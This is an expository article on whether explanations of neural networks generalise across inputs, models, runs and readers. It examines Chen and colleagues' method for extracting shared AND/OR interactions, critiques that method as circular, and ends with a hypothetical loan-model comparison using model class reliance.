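# Generalisable explanations of neural networks, and how they relate to generalisation to new data, domains and tasks

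## What does it mean for an explanation to generalise?

A deep neural network (DNN) is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. A network generalises when it performs well on data that was not used to set those numbers. In interpretability, the field that studies how networks arrive at their outputs, some researchers also call an explanation generalisable if the pattern that accounts for one network's output also appears in other networks trained for the same task. Researchers disagree about how far this property bears on a network's performance on new data.

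In an invented example, two networks, A and B, label film reviews as positive or negative. Each labels 920 out of 1,000 unfamiliar reviews correctly. In both networks, "not" and "good" together push the label towards negative in a way that the two words taken separately do not. B, but not A, also leans towards negative whenever the words "they said" appear. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses "they said" to illustrate a pattern present in one network and absent from another.

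### Training, test data and error

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron. It takes a list of input numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function $\sigma$:

$$\nu(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

In the simplest design, neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next (Petersen and Zech, 2024, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers mentioned above.

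Training means finding good values for them. The training data consist of $m$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, here a review and its correct label. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's output $\Phi(x_i)$ lies from $y_i$, and the training procedure changes the parameters in small steps so as to lower the average loss, or training error:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\Phi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}(\Phi(x_i), y_i)$$

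A training run usually starts from randomly chosen weights and goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed normally end with different parameters, and A and B could have come from two such runs.

A network can reach a low training error by memorising its examples. What users care about is the error to expect on a fresh pair $(x, y)$, drawn from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as the training data:

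$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\Phi(x), y)\big]$$

Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly without the whole distribution, which is never available. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the usual way to estimate it, by applying the training-error formula to a separate test set. This method assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

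The difference $\mathcal{R}(\Phi) - \widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\Phi)$ is the generalisation gap. For classifiers, *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) estimates it as training accuracy minus test accuracy. If A labels 96% of its training reviews correctly and 92% of the test reviews, its gap is four percentage points. A network can have a small gap but a large error. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained network, which does about equally badly on both sets. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses "generalization error" for the expected error, but another textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), notes that the term sometimes refers to the gap.

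### New data, new domains and new tasks

For decades, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) mostly split one collection of text at random into training and test sets. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in the field. They describe a series of findings that networks with excellent scores on random splits failed when the test data were of a different kind from the training data. A random split tests performance on new data of the same kind, so it does not show how a network will perform in a new domain or on a new task.

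A change of domain means that the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ of inputs and labels differs from that of the training data. Since $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, this can happen in two ways. The inputs may change, as when A and B move from film reviews to reviews of kitchen appliances. The right label for a given input may also change. For example, the one-word review "unpredictable" is positive for a thriller but negative for an oven. Hupkes and colleagues concede that "domain" has no precise definition and broadly covers collections of text that differ in topic or style. One of their examples is a sentiment classifier applied to reviews of products launched after its training data were collected.

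The test score of 920 out of 1,000 does not predict how A and B will compare on appliances. Customers may write "they said it would arrive on Tuesday, and it did", in which case B's habit will make it get some answers wrong. But if buyers of appliances mostly write "they said" when a shop has broken a promise, B will score higher than A.

A new task is a different job, such as picking out the reviews whose writers want a refund. A classifier that outputs only "positive" or "negative" cannot express the answer, so researchers add parameters and train further or, with a large language model, describe the task in the prompt. The question is then how well the network's existing knowledge transfers to the new task. Hupkes and colleagues observe that "task" can mean a classic problem, such as predicting the next word, or part of that problem, such as using "any" and "ever" correctly.

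### What can vary when an explanation generalises

Here, an explanation is a statement of what in the input or inside a network produces the network's output. It may be a heat map over the pixels of a photograph, a list of phrases, or a description of some internal part. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the network computes. An explanation of B that lists "not good" and leaves out "they said" may look sensible, but it is less faithful than one that lists both.

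A common test of faithfulness deletes the parts of an input that the explanation marks as important and measures how far the network's score drops. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) note in *How Good is your Explanation?* that an explanation method could do well on such tests even when the network's predictions are random. Faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the network, so even a bad network can have a perfectly faithful explanation.

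An explanation generalises if it still holds when something changes, and authors differ in what they change. The simplest thing to change is the inputs. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats an explanation as generalisable if it applies across different samples of the same behaviour of a network. Its test randomly splits the images that show the behaviour into two halves and lists the $K$ most frequent explanations in each. The score is the number of explanations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For B, the corresponding question would be whether "they said" ranks high in both halves of the reviews it labels negative. Two explanations that differ by a single concept count as entirely different, so longer explanations tend to score lower.

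Another choice is to keep the input and change the trained model. Chen and colleagues call an interaction (an effect that depends jointly on several input variables) generalisable if their method can extract it from each of several DNNs trained for the same task. "Not good" meets this definition for A and B, but "they said" does not.

Fel and colleagues change the model by changing its training data. They divide the data into $k$ parts and train $k$ networks, each without one of the parts. For a given image, they measure the distance between the heat map from a network that saw it in training and the heat map from one that did not. The score is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the average distance, so identical explanations score 1. They compare heat maps only for the same image because, in two different photographs, the same pixels may matter because of different features, and the same feature may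 appear in different places. Their definition of generalisability also includes faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation truly reflects the network's decision process. This is a separate property, since two networks can agree closely on explanations that misdescribe them both.

An explanation can change between runs even when the model and input stay the same, because many explanation methods make random choices. Chen and colleagues applied an earlier extraction method twice to the same sentence and the same copy of BERT, a widely used language network, with different starting values for the method. They kept the 100 strongest interactions of each type from each run, and only 21% overlapped. When comparing models, if "they said" appears on the list for B but not on the list for A, the first thing to check is whether it also appears on a list from a second run on B.

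Finally, the reader may change. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, study chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They give one model's text to other models and treat the explanation as more generalisable the more often the others then reach the same answer. This differs from faithfulness, since a text may lead its readers to an answer without describing how the model that wrote it worked. It also differs from accuracy, since the models sometimes followed a shared text to the same wrong answer. Most readers will guess B's label if they learn that a review contains "not good", but far fewer will guess it from "they said".

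| What generalises | Held fixed | What varies | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network, to new data of the same kind | The trained network and the source of the data | The individual examples | Low error on unseen examples |
| A network, to a new domain | The trained network and the task | Topic, style or origin of the data | Low error on examples from the new domain |
| A network, to a new task | What the network has already learned | The job | Good performance on the new job, often after further training or a prompt |
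| An explanation, across inputs | The network, its behaviour and the explanation method | The sample of inputs | The same explanations are frequent in separate samples |
| An explanation, across models | The task, the input and the explanation method | Seed, size, architecture or training data | The same pattern, or a very similar one, appears in each model |
| An explanation, across runs | The network, the input and the explanation method | The method's own random choices | Separate runs return the same patterns |
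| An explanation, across readers | The problem and the text of the explanation | The model or person who reads it | Readers reach the same answer |

Tests of whether an explanation generalises mostly compare patterns or answers with one another, rather than with correct answers, as tests of a network's generalisation must. Two networks that share a mistake can therefore score as well as two that share a sound rule. Fel and colleagues partly address this by computing their score only from images that both networks label correctly.

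Some claims about A and B concern how well the networks generalise, and others concern how far an explanation generalises. "Both label 92% of the test reviews correctly" and "B does worse on appliance reviews" are claims about the networks' generalisation. "'Not good' acts as a unit in both" is a claim about the explanation's, and it would still be true if both networks classified reviews badly. "Only B reacts to 'they said'" is also about the explanation. It does not show that B is inaccurate, or that an account of B that mentions the phrase is unfaithful. "B does worse on appliance reviews because it reacts to 'they said'" links B's performance to a cause, and that link needs its own evidence. One could delete the phrase from the appliance reviews and see whether B's extra errors disappear.

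### What "trained for the same task" leaves open

The comparison across models is also difficult because "trained for the same task" does not specify how the models may differ. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture (the layout of its parts, including its size), its initial parameters and its training data. Two instances can differ in any of these and still count as trained for the same task.

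Chen and colleagues compare pairs of models that differ in a wide range of ways. For sentiment classification, they use the base and large versions of BERT, which differ in size. For recognising handwritten digits, they use ResNet-20 and VGG-16, two image networks with different architectures and the same training set. For next-word prediction, they use LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, two language models that differ in architecture and training text.

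Each kind of difference between networks tests something else. Changing the seed tests whether a pattern depends on chance in one training run. Changing the size tests whether smaller networks have the capacity for the pattern, and changing the architecture tests whether it depends on how the parts connect. Changing the training data tests whether the pattern is specific to one collection of examples. So if B reacts to "they said" and A does not, the possible reasons depend on how the two networks differ. If only the seeds differ, chance in training made the difference. If B is much larger, it may have learned a real but rare regularity that A lacked the capacity to learn. If B was trained on reviews from a second website, A may never have had the chance to learn the phrase.

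Agreement between networks is just as ambiguous, because it can reflect a quirk of their shared training data. If most of the training reviews containing the word "sequel" happened to be negative, networks with different seeds could all learn to treat the word as a sign of a negative review. Agreement between networks trained on separately collected reviews would be better evidence that a pattern holds for reviews in general, though separate collections can share quirks too.

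Trott's experiments are at the narrow end of the range. They use nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data. Trott also notes that the models available for study don't represent all the models that could exist, since research and commercial interests determine which ones get built. Finding a pattern in every model examined may therefore be a severe or a very mild test of whether it generalises, depending on which models were examined.

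Researchers disagree about whether an explanation is better when it covers only what models share, or whether an explanation of model B should include "they said" simply because B uses it. They also have yet to settle whether they can infer anything about new data from agreement between models. Chen and colleagues imply that they can when they suggest treating unshared interactions as out-of-distribution information, meaning signals from outside the task's usual data.

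## How are explanatory patterns shared by several models defined and extracted?

To claim that "not good" acts as a unit in both A and B, one needs a way to measure the joint effect of two words on a network's output, and a rule for deciding when two networks have the same effect. Chen and colleagues propose both. They break a network's output into the effects of single words and groups of words. Many such breakdowns are possible, so they look for one in which several networks share as many strong effects as possible, and then count the shared effects.

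### Measuring a joint effect

To take the measurement, researchers hide, or mask, words by replacing the numbers that represent them inside the network with fixed baseline numbers, then record the output $v$. For a classifier, $v$ is usually the log odds of the correct label, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when the network gives the label a probability of 50%, 1 at about 73% and 5 at about 99%.

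Suppose a negative review contains the phrase "left me cold". With both "left" and "cold" hidden, the output is 0. With only "left" visible it is 1, with only "cold" visible it is also 1, and with both visible it is 5. The aim is to give every group of words an effect, so that the output always equals the sum of the effects whose words are all visible. Working upwards from the smallest group, "left" must have an effect of 1 and "cold" an effect of 1. That leaves $5 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 3$ for the pair. The general formula for a group $S$ is:

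$$I_{\text{and}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

Here $x_T$ is the input with only the words in $T$ visible. The sign is plus if $T$ leaves out an even number of the words in $S$ and minus if that number is odd. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in a 1963 paper on bargaining, and researchers call it the Harsanyi dividend or, in this field, the AND interaction. The number of words in $S$ is the interaction's order. Single words count as interactions of order one, even though they involve no interaction between words, and the results on sharing between models include them.

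Some words work differently. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", an example from Chen and colleagues, either adjective is enough to make the sentence negative. If the four outputs are 0, 2, 2 and 2, the AND formula gives each adjective an effect of 2 and the pair an effect of −2, which corrects for counting the same thing twice. An OR interaction is simpler here. It takes effect as soon as any word in the group is visible:

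$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_{N \setminus T})$$

$N$ is the set of words under study, and $N \setminus T$ is the set of words left after hiding those in $T$. For the two adjectives, the formula gives $-(2 - 2 - 2 + 0) = 2$, and the single-word effects are zero, so one number describes all four outputs. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023), a technical note by Mingjie Li and Quanshi Zhang, proposed using the two types together.

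Interactions give more detail than attributions, which assign each input variable a single score. A word's Shapley value, a widely used attribution, is the sum of the AND interactions that include the word, each divided by the number of words in that interaction. Both "left" and "cold" get $1 + 3/2 = 2.5$. A network with outputs of 0, 2.5, 2.5 and 5 would give them the same scores without any joint effect. Two networks can therefore have the same attributions but combine the words differently.

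### When a few interactions are enough

Adding up the AND interactions among the visible words gives back the network's output for every masked version of the input:

$$v(x_T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} I_{\text{and}}(S)$$

Chen and colleagues call this universal matching. They prove it by substituting the definition of $I_{\text{and}}$ into the sum and collecting the terms. If a smaller set $L$ lacks $k$ of the words in $T$, its output has a total coefficient of $\sum_m (-1)^m \binom{k}{m} = (1-1)^k = 0$, so only $v(x_T)$ remains. The proof for OR interactions is similar, but the sum is over all groups with at least one visible word.

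This holds for any function, including an untrained network. With $n$ words there are $2^n$ masked versions of the input and $2^n$ AND interactions, so the full list of interactions is just the outputs in another form. An explanation is useful only if a small part of the list is enough.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that this is usually true under three assumptions. They define $\bar{u}(m)$ as the average output over all ways of leaving $m$ words visible, minus the output with all words hidden.

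1. No interaction has an order above some limit $M$.
2. The average output never falls as more words become visible: $\bar{u}(m') \le \bar{u}(m)$ whenever $m' \le m$.
3. The average output does not collapse when words disappear: $\bar{u}(m') \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar{u}(m)$ for some positive constant $p$. If $p = 1$, hiding half of the words removes at most half of the average output.

The number of order-$k$ interactions with strength at least $\tau$ then grows no faster than $n^{p+\delta}/(\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|)$. The term $\delta$ is a correction from the proof, and $\eta^{(k)}$ is the proportion of the order-$k$ effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. This limit is much lower than the number of possible groups unless the effects cancel almost completely.

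Ren and colleagues checked the assumptions on 1,000 sentences with three language models, choosing ten words from each sentence. The second assumption held for 84.52% of sentences in LLaMA-7B, 87.46% in Aquila-7B and 89.87% in OPT-1.3B. The value of $p$ mostly lay between 0.9 and 1.5. They set $M$ to 9, which excludes only the interaction that involves all ten words. Of the 1,024 possible interactions, an average of 29 to 51 per sentence were salient, meaning that their strength exceeded 5% of the strongest interaction's. The theoretical limits averaged 184 to 293, so the theorem allows several times more salient interactions than the models had. Sentences that violated the second assumption averaged more salient interactions, 43 to 80, but these were still few compared with 1,024. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), an earlier version of the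 paper, explains that these counts cover only AND interactions, after the removal of small noise from the outputs.

Ren and colleagues also describe five cases in which interactions are not sparse. In one, the network must classify a string of digits by whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s, so the answer depends on every digit. Another is an OR relationship among many image patches, as when any blue patch is enough to recognise the sky. This OR relationship breaks up into many AND interactions.

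*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) reduces the assumptions to two: the average output must rise as more of the input becomes visible, and it must rise smoothly. The paper counts AND and OR interactions together in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes. Each network had between 10 and 79 salient interactions on average, and the 100 strongest reproduced the outputs almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.997).

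### Why matching is not enough

An explanation that uses both types must first divide the output into a part for AND interactions and a part for OR interactions. Chen and colleagues write the two parts as:

$$v_{\text{and}}(x_T) = 0.5\,v(x_T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(x_T) = 0.5\,v(x_T) - \gamma_T$$

Matching holds for any value of $\gamma_T$, because the two parts always add up to $v(x_T)$. For an input of ten words, the explanation has 2,048 interactions to match 1,024 network outputs, so the 1,024 values of $\gamma_T$ can be chosen freely.

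Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of five variables, each 0 or 1:

$$f(x) = (x_4 \vee x_5) + (x_3 \wedge x_4) + (x_2 \wedge x_3) + (x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3)$$

The function can be described with three AND interactions and one OR interaction. Because $x_4 \vee x_5$ equals $x_4 + x_5 - (x_4 \wedge x_5)$, it can also be described with six AND interactions. Both descriptions are correct for all 32 inputs. Someone who explained one network in the first way and an identical network in the second would conclude that the two networks differ.

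The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest description. The earlier method chooses the $\gamma_T$ that minimise the total strength of all interactions, known as the $\ell_1$ norm:

$$\min_{\{\gamma_T\}} \|\mathbf{I}_{\text{and}}\|_1 + \|\mathbf{I}_{\text{or}}\|_1$$

For the five-variable function, this favours the first description, with a total of 4 against 6. But it does not always decide between descriptions. Here are three ways to describe the outputs for "left" and "cold" (0, 1, 1 and 5) in an example that is not from the paper.

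| Description | "left" | "cold" | "left" AND "cold" | "left" OR "cold" | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND interactions only | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| OR interactions only | 4 | 4 | 0 | −3 | 11 |
| Both types | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The first and third descriptions have the same total strength. The effects in any description must add up to 5, the difference between the output with everything visible and the output with everything hidden, so the total strength can't be lower than 5. Every description without negative effects has a total strength of exactly 5. A search for the best description may stop at any of these, depending on where it starts.

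This happened with BERT. Between two runs, Chen and colleagues found overlaps of 10.90% for AND and 16.18% for OR in BERT-base, and of 17.84% and 20.90% in BERT-large, the last being the 21% mentioned earlier. If the sentence had ten variable words, two random lists of 100 out of 1,024 would overlap by about 9.8%, a calculation that the paper does not include. For AND interactions in BERT-base, the two runs therefore overlapped hardly more than chance would predict. Using lists of 100 may have exaggerated the disagreement, since they probably include many weak effects whose ranking is unstable.

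### Defining and rewarding what networks share

Chen and colleagues respond by making agreement between networks part of the definition of a good explanation. Given $m$ networks trained for the same task and a single input, they collect the salient AND interactions of each network $i$:

$$\Omega^{\text{and},(i)} = \{S \subseteq N : |I^{(i)}_{\text{and}}(S)| > \tau^{(i)}\}$$

An interaction is generalisable if it belongs to the sets of all $m$ networks. The generalisation power of network $i$'s interactions is the shared fraction:

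$$s^{(i)}_{\text{and}} = \frac{\big|\bigcap_{j=1}^{m} \Omega^{\text{and},(j)}\big|}{\big|\Omega^{\text{and},(i)}\big|}$$

OR interactions are scored separately in the same way. If network A has four salient interactions, network B has five, and three are in both sets, the score is 0.75 for A and 0.6 for B. Adding a third network can shrink the shared set but not enlarge it. The definition compares absolute strengths, so a pair of words that raises the output in one network and lowers it in the other still counts as shared.

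The new method chooses the values of $\gamma_T$ for all the networks together. It arranges the interactions in a table $\mathbb{I}$ with one row for each group of words and one column for each network, and adds up only the largest absolute value in each row:

$$\min_{\{\gamma^{(1)}_T,\dots,\gamma^{(m)}_T\}} \|\text{rowmax}(\mathbb{I}_{\text{and}})\|_1 + \|\text{rowmax}(\mathbb{I}_{\text{or}})\|_1$$

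Suppose there are two networks and two possible interactions. If the first network has strengths (2, 0) and the second has (0, 2), the largest strength for each interaction is 2, so the new loss is 4. If both networks have (2, 0), the largest strengths are 2 and 0, so the loss is 2. The ordinary $\ell_1$ norm is 4 in both cases. Once one network has an interaction, the others can have it at up to the same strength without increasing the new loss.

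That creates a new problem, because anything below the row's maximum costs nothing. The optimisation can lower the cost of the strongest interactions by spreading their effects over many weaker ones that carry no penalty, and the explanation fills up with redundant terms. Chen and colleagues therefore add back a share of the ordinary penalty, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\min \big(\|\text{rowmax}(\mathbb{I}_{\text{and}})\|_1 + \|\text{rowmax}(\mathbb{I}_{\text{or}})\|_1\big) + \alpha\big(\|\mathbb{I}_{\text{and}}\|_1 + \|\mathbb{I}_{\text{or}}\|_1\big)$$

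In the example, the costs become $4 + 4\alpha$ without sharing and $2 + 4\alpha$ with it. The cost without sharing is twice as high at $\alpha = 0$, but only a third higher at $\alpha = 1$ (8 against 6).

The computer starts from initial values of $\gamma_T$, calculates all the interactions and the loss, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats until the loss settles. Because this optimisation is difficult, Chen and colleagues also assume that well-trained networks divide their outputs in similar ways. They write $\gamma^{(i)}_T = \bar{\gamma}_T + \hat{\gamma}^{(i)}_T$, where $\bar{\gamma}_T$ is common to all the networks and $\hat{\gamma}^{(i)}_T$ is specific to network $i$. They limit the specific part to half the average difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked input.

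Small fluctuations in the output can also make large groups of words look salient in one network and not in another. An AND interaction of order $|T|$ is a sum of $2^{|T|}$ outputs with plus and minus signs. If each output contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the interaction's noise has variance $2^{|T|}\sigma^2$, which is $2\sigma^2$ for a single word, $32\sigma^2$ for five words and $1{,}024\sigma^2$ for ten. To reduce this noise, the method also learns a small error term for each masked input and removes it from the output. The term can't exceed 2% of the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked input.

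### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the three pairs of networks named earlier.

| Task | Networks | Inputs explained | Variables in each input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative | BERT-base and BERT-large | 200 sentences | Up to 10 word tokens | 91.32% and 93.26% |
| Predicting the next word | LLaMA and OPT-1.3B | Openings of documents, usually 30 words | 10 words | Not given |
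| Telling a handwritten 3 from other digits | ResNet-20 and VGG-16 | 100 images of a 3 | 8 patches of 3 × 3 pixels | 100% for both |

Chen and colleagues use few variables because each additional one doubles the number of masked versions, and ten already took about 45 seconds per sentence for the BERT pair. The other words stay visible as a constant background, so the interactions explain only how the network combines the selected variables, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For the text tasks, they selected words at random after excluding those with little meaning of their own. For the images, they picked patches of the digit by hand.

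In all three tasks, the new method gave a higher shared fraction than the earlier one, regardless of how many top interactions were compared. For example, in a review sentence about watching *The Ring*, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions with the new method and 16 with the earlier one. However, the new explanations were slightly less sparse.

Low-order interactions were more likely to be shared than high-order ones. The networks in the language-model pair also resembled each other more than the two BERT models did, so the new method added less there. Chen and colleagues found the same with LLaMA and Aquila-7B. They suggest that small models learn incorrect interactions and lack the capacity to remove them, but they attribute this idea to ongoing research.

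They also varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 on the BERT pair. The shared fraction fell as $\alpha$ rose, while sparsity hardly changed. This fits the arithmetic above, since a larger $\alpha$ reduces the relative advantage of sharing. The result confirms that the row-maximum term produces the additional agreement.

Chen and colleagues infer from the similarity between ResNet-20 and VGG-16 that a task probably has a set of "ultimate interactions" on which well-trained networks converge. A single pair of networks is limited evidence for this. The task, telling a 3 from other digits, was also easy, and both networks already did it perfectly.

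### How much of the agreement comes from the method?

The main weakness of the design is that it is circular. The method searches for descriptions that make the networks' interactions coincide, and the experiments then measure how far they coincide. A higher score than that of a method not optimised for agreement shows that the optimisation works, but it is much weaker evidence that the networks have learned the same things.

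The "left me cold" example shows how the two can differ. A second network might not detect the idiom and only add the effects of the two words, giving outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The plain description gives this network an effect of 1 for "left", 1 for "cold" and nothing for the pair. An effect of 1 for "left" AND "cold" plus an effect of 1 for "left" OR "cold" produces the same outputs. The first network has a similar description, with an effect of 4 for AND and 1 for OR.

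| Description of both networks | Network that knows the idiom | Network that adds the words | Loss | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND interactions only | "left" 1, "cold" 1, AND 3 | "left" 1, "cold" 1 | $5 + 7\alpha$ | 2/3 and 1 |
| Both types | AND 4, OR 1 | AND 1, OR 1 | $5 + 7\alpha$ | 1 and 1 |

Both descriptions have the same loss, but in the second the networks share everything, and the joint effect of "left" and "cold" appears in a network that has no special response to the phrase. A shared interaction therefore need not correspond to a shared response, although this invented two-word case doesn't show how often this happens in BERT.

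The common part of the split, $\bar{\gamma}_T$, has a similar effect. Changing it adds the same amounts to every network's interactions, whatever the networks compute. The penalty on total strength discourages large additions but does not rule them out.

Chen and colleagues answer this in part by pointing out that the interactions match each network's outputs under any split, even if the optimisation fails to find the best one. Choosing a description because another network shares it therefore does not make it wrong about the first network's outputs. When several descriptions fit equally well, one could reasonably prefer the one that makes comparison easiest. The outputs also limit what the optimisation can do. In the two-word example, the AND effect of the pair minus its OR effect must be 3 in the first network and 0 in the second, under every split. But matching the outputs doesn't show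 that shared interactions are more faithful, because the unshared descriptions match just as well.

The number of shared interactions is also hard to interpret without knowing how many would coincide by chance, and Chen and colleagues give no such baseline. A rough calculation, again not from the paper, suggests how much this matters. Ten variables have 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions. Two random selections of 50 would share about 1.2 ($50 \times 50 / 2{,}048$), so both 25 and 16 would be well above chance. However, strong interactions may not be spread evenly over the orders. There are only 110 possible interactions of order one or two, and if both selections came only from these, about 23 would coincide by chance. If they came from orders one to three, the figure would be about 7. Some of the interactions the paper displays involve seven or more words, so 23 is too high for this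 sentence. A proper baseline would shuffle each network's interactions within each order and count the matches that remain.

The finding that models share more at low orders needs the same caution. Ten words form 45 pairs but 252 groups of five, so two lists are more likely to overlap by chance on pairs. Noise also disturbs pairs much less. If networks mostly agree on simple patterns, they should share more at low orders, but these two facts would produce some of that difference anyway.

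The definition allows any number of networks, but each experiment uses only two, so the results don't show how quickly the shared set shrinks as more networks are added. No pair differs only in its random seed, so the experiments can't separate chance in training from the effects of size or architecture. Chen and colleagues also report repeated runs on a single network only for the earlier method. If two runs of the new method on the same pair gave different shared interactions, the shared set would be less trustworthy than its size suggests.

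A fairer test would use two networks to choose the common part of the split, keep it fixed, and then count how many of the shared interactions appear in a third network that played no part in the choice. Researchers could also pair a trained network with an untrained one. If the method found many shared interactions in that pair too, the figure of 25 out of 50 would be weak evidence that trained networks learn the same interactions.

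### Later tests

Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of larger language models: Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They made two useful changes. They counted an AND interaction as shared only if it pushed the output in the same direction in both models, and they explained only next words to which both models assigned the highest probability, so that the two explanations concerned the same prediction. Sharing was again highest for single words and pairs. They drew no strong conclusions about orders eight to ten, where very few interactions were salient. The extraction method came from earlier work on shared interactions, so the concern about how it finds agreement remains, although the requirement on direction makes the count stricter.

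*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) likewise reports that two networks trained for the same task overlap more in their low-order interactions than in their high-order ones. Its overlap score divides the interactions found in both networks by those found in at least one, so the score is the same for both networks.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, removed progressively more parameters from image networks and compared each pruned network with the original. An interaction counts as preserved if it is present in both networks with the same sign, and stronger interactions carry more weight in the score. Interactions among up to three variables were mostly preserved until pruning was heavy, when accuracy also began to drop sharply. Some agreement is expected because a pruned network inherits its remaining parameters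 from the original. The experiment therefore shows which patterns survive pruning in one network, but not whether separately trained networks learn the same ones.

Quanshi Zhang is the corresponding author of the original paper and a co-author of both 2026 papers, so neither is an independent replication. Zhang and colleagues also concede that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network computes. If two networks had both learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, a person could state their shared rule in one sentence, but an interaction-based explanation would need a long list of effects.

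## Should an explanation describe one model or what many models share?

Suppose a fairer test confirmed that networks A and B both treat "not good" as a unit and that only B reacts to "they said". Someone explaining B would still have to decide whether to mention "they said". Leaving it out would make the explanation fit both networks, but it would fit B less closely.

Trott frames the choice with two terms from psychology. Idiographic research describes individual cases, and nomothetic research looks for general laws. An idiographic study of a language model might produce a list of the attention heads that perform some function, such as head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4. An attention head is a component that moves information between words, and each layer has several. The list may be enough for someone studying only that model, but it does not help anyone find the function in another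 model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks with the same architecture and training data can use different heads for the same purpose.

Trott considers the objection that interpretability is idiographic, meaning that it aims to explain individual models rather than models in general. He accepts that generalisability would then not matter. But he replies that researchers do seem to want general results, since one of the field's main goals is to find universal circuits, which are groups of connected components that do the same job in many models. This fairly describes what many researchers want, but it is not a reason for someone who needs to know about one particular model to want the same.

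General claims also require a representative sample, and Trott points out that nobody has worked out what that would be for language models. He compares this to cognitive science, where studies have long overrepresented English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

### Two loan models with equal accuracy

This hypothetical example shows what each kind of explanation is good for. A lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 300 of whom defaulted. It would choose one of two models that predict default, and reject every applicant that model predicts will default. Both models predict default for everyone with a recent missed payment. The income model also predicts it for people with low incomes, and the postcode model for people in certain postcodes.

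| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 200 | 120 | Reject | Reject |
| No missed payment, low income, listed postcode | 150 | 90 | Reject | Reject |
| No missed payment, low income, other postcode | 50 | 25 | Reject | Approve |
| No missed payment, higher income, listed postcode | 50 | 25 | Approve | Reject |
| No missed payment, higher income, other postcode | 550 | 40 | Approve | Approve |

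Each model is wrong about 230 borrowers, so both are 77% accurate, but they disagree about 100 borrowers. The rule they share is about missed payments.

That is useful to a lender who wants to know what goes along with default. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, developed a measure for this purpose. They begin with a single model's reliance on a variable:

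$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{error after shuffling the variable's values among people}}{\text{error before}}$$

A model that ignores the variable has a reliance of 1. A Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen type whose error is within a margin $\epsilon$ of a reference model's, so its models perform about equally well. The lowest and highest reliance in the set are the model class reliance.

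To apply this to the loan models, assume that among borrowers with a missed payment, a quarter have low incomes, a quarter live in listed postcodes, and 60% default whatever their income and postcode. Shuffling the postcodes raises the postcode model's errors from 230 to 370 on average. The 80 errors among people with a missed payment don't change. Among everyone else, the model misses 135 of the 180 defaults, up from 65, and rejects 155 people who would have repaid, up from 85.

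| Variable shuffled | Reliance of the income model | Reliance of the postcode model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Income | 1.61 | 1 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1.61 |

The lender might have concluded from the postcode model alone that an address matters more than a missed payment. Comparing the two models shows that income and postcode can replace each other, but both models lose accuracy without the payment history. Reporting a range is also more informative than reporting only what the models share, because the range shows where they differ.

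The result depends on which models the lender counts as good enough. A model that uses only income makes 260 errors. If the lender accepts models up to three percentage points less accurate, the set includes this one, and the lowest reliance on missed payments falls to 1.

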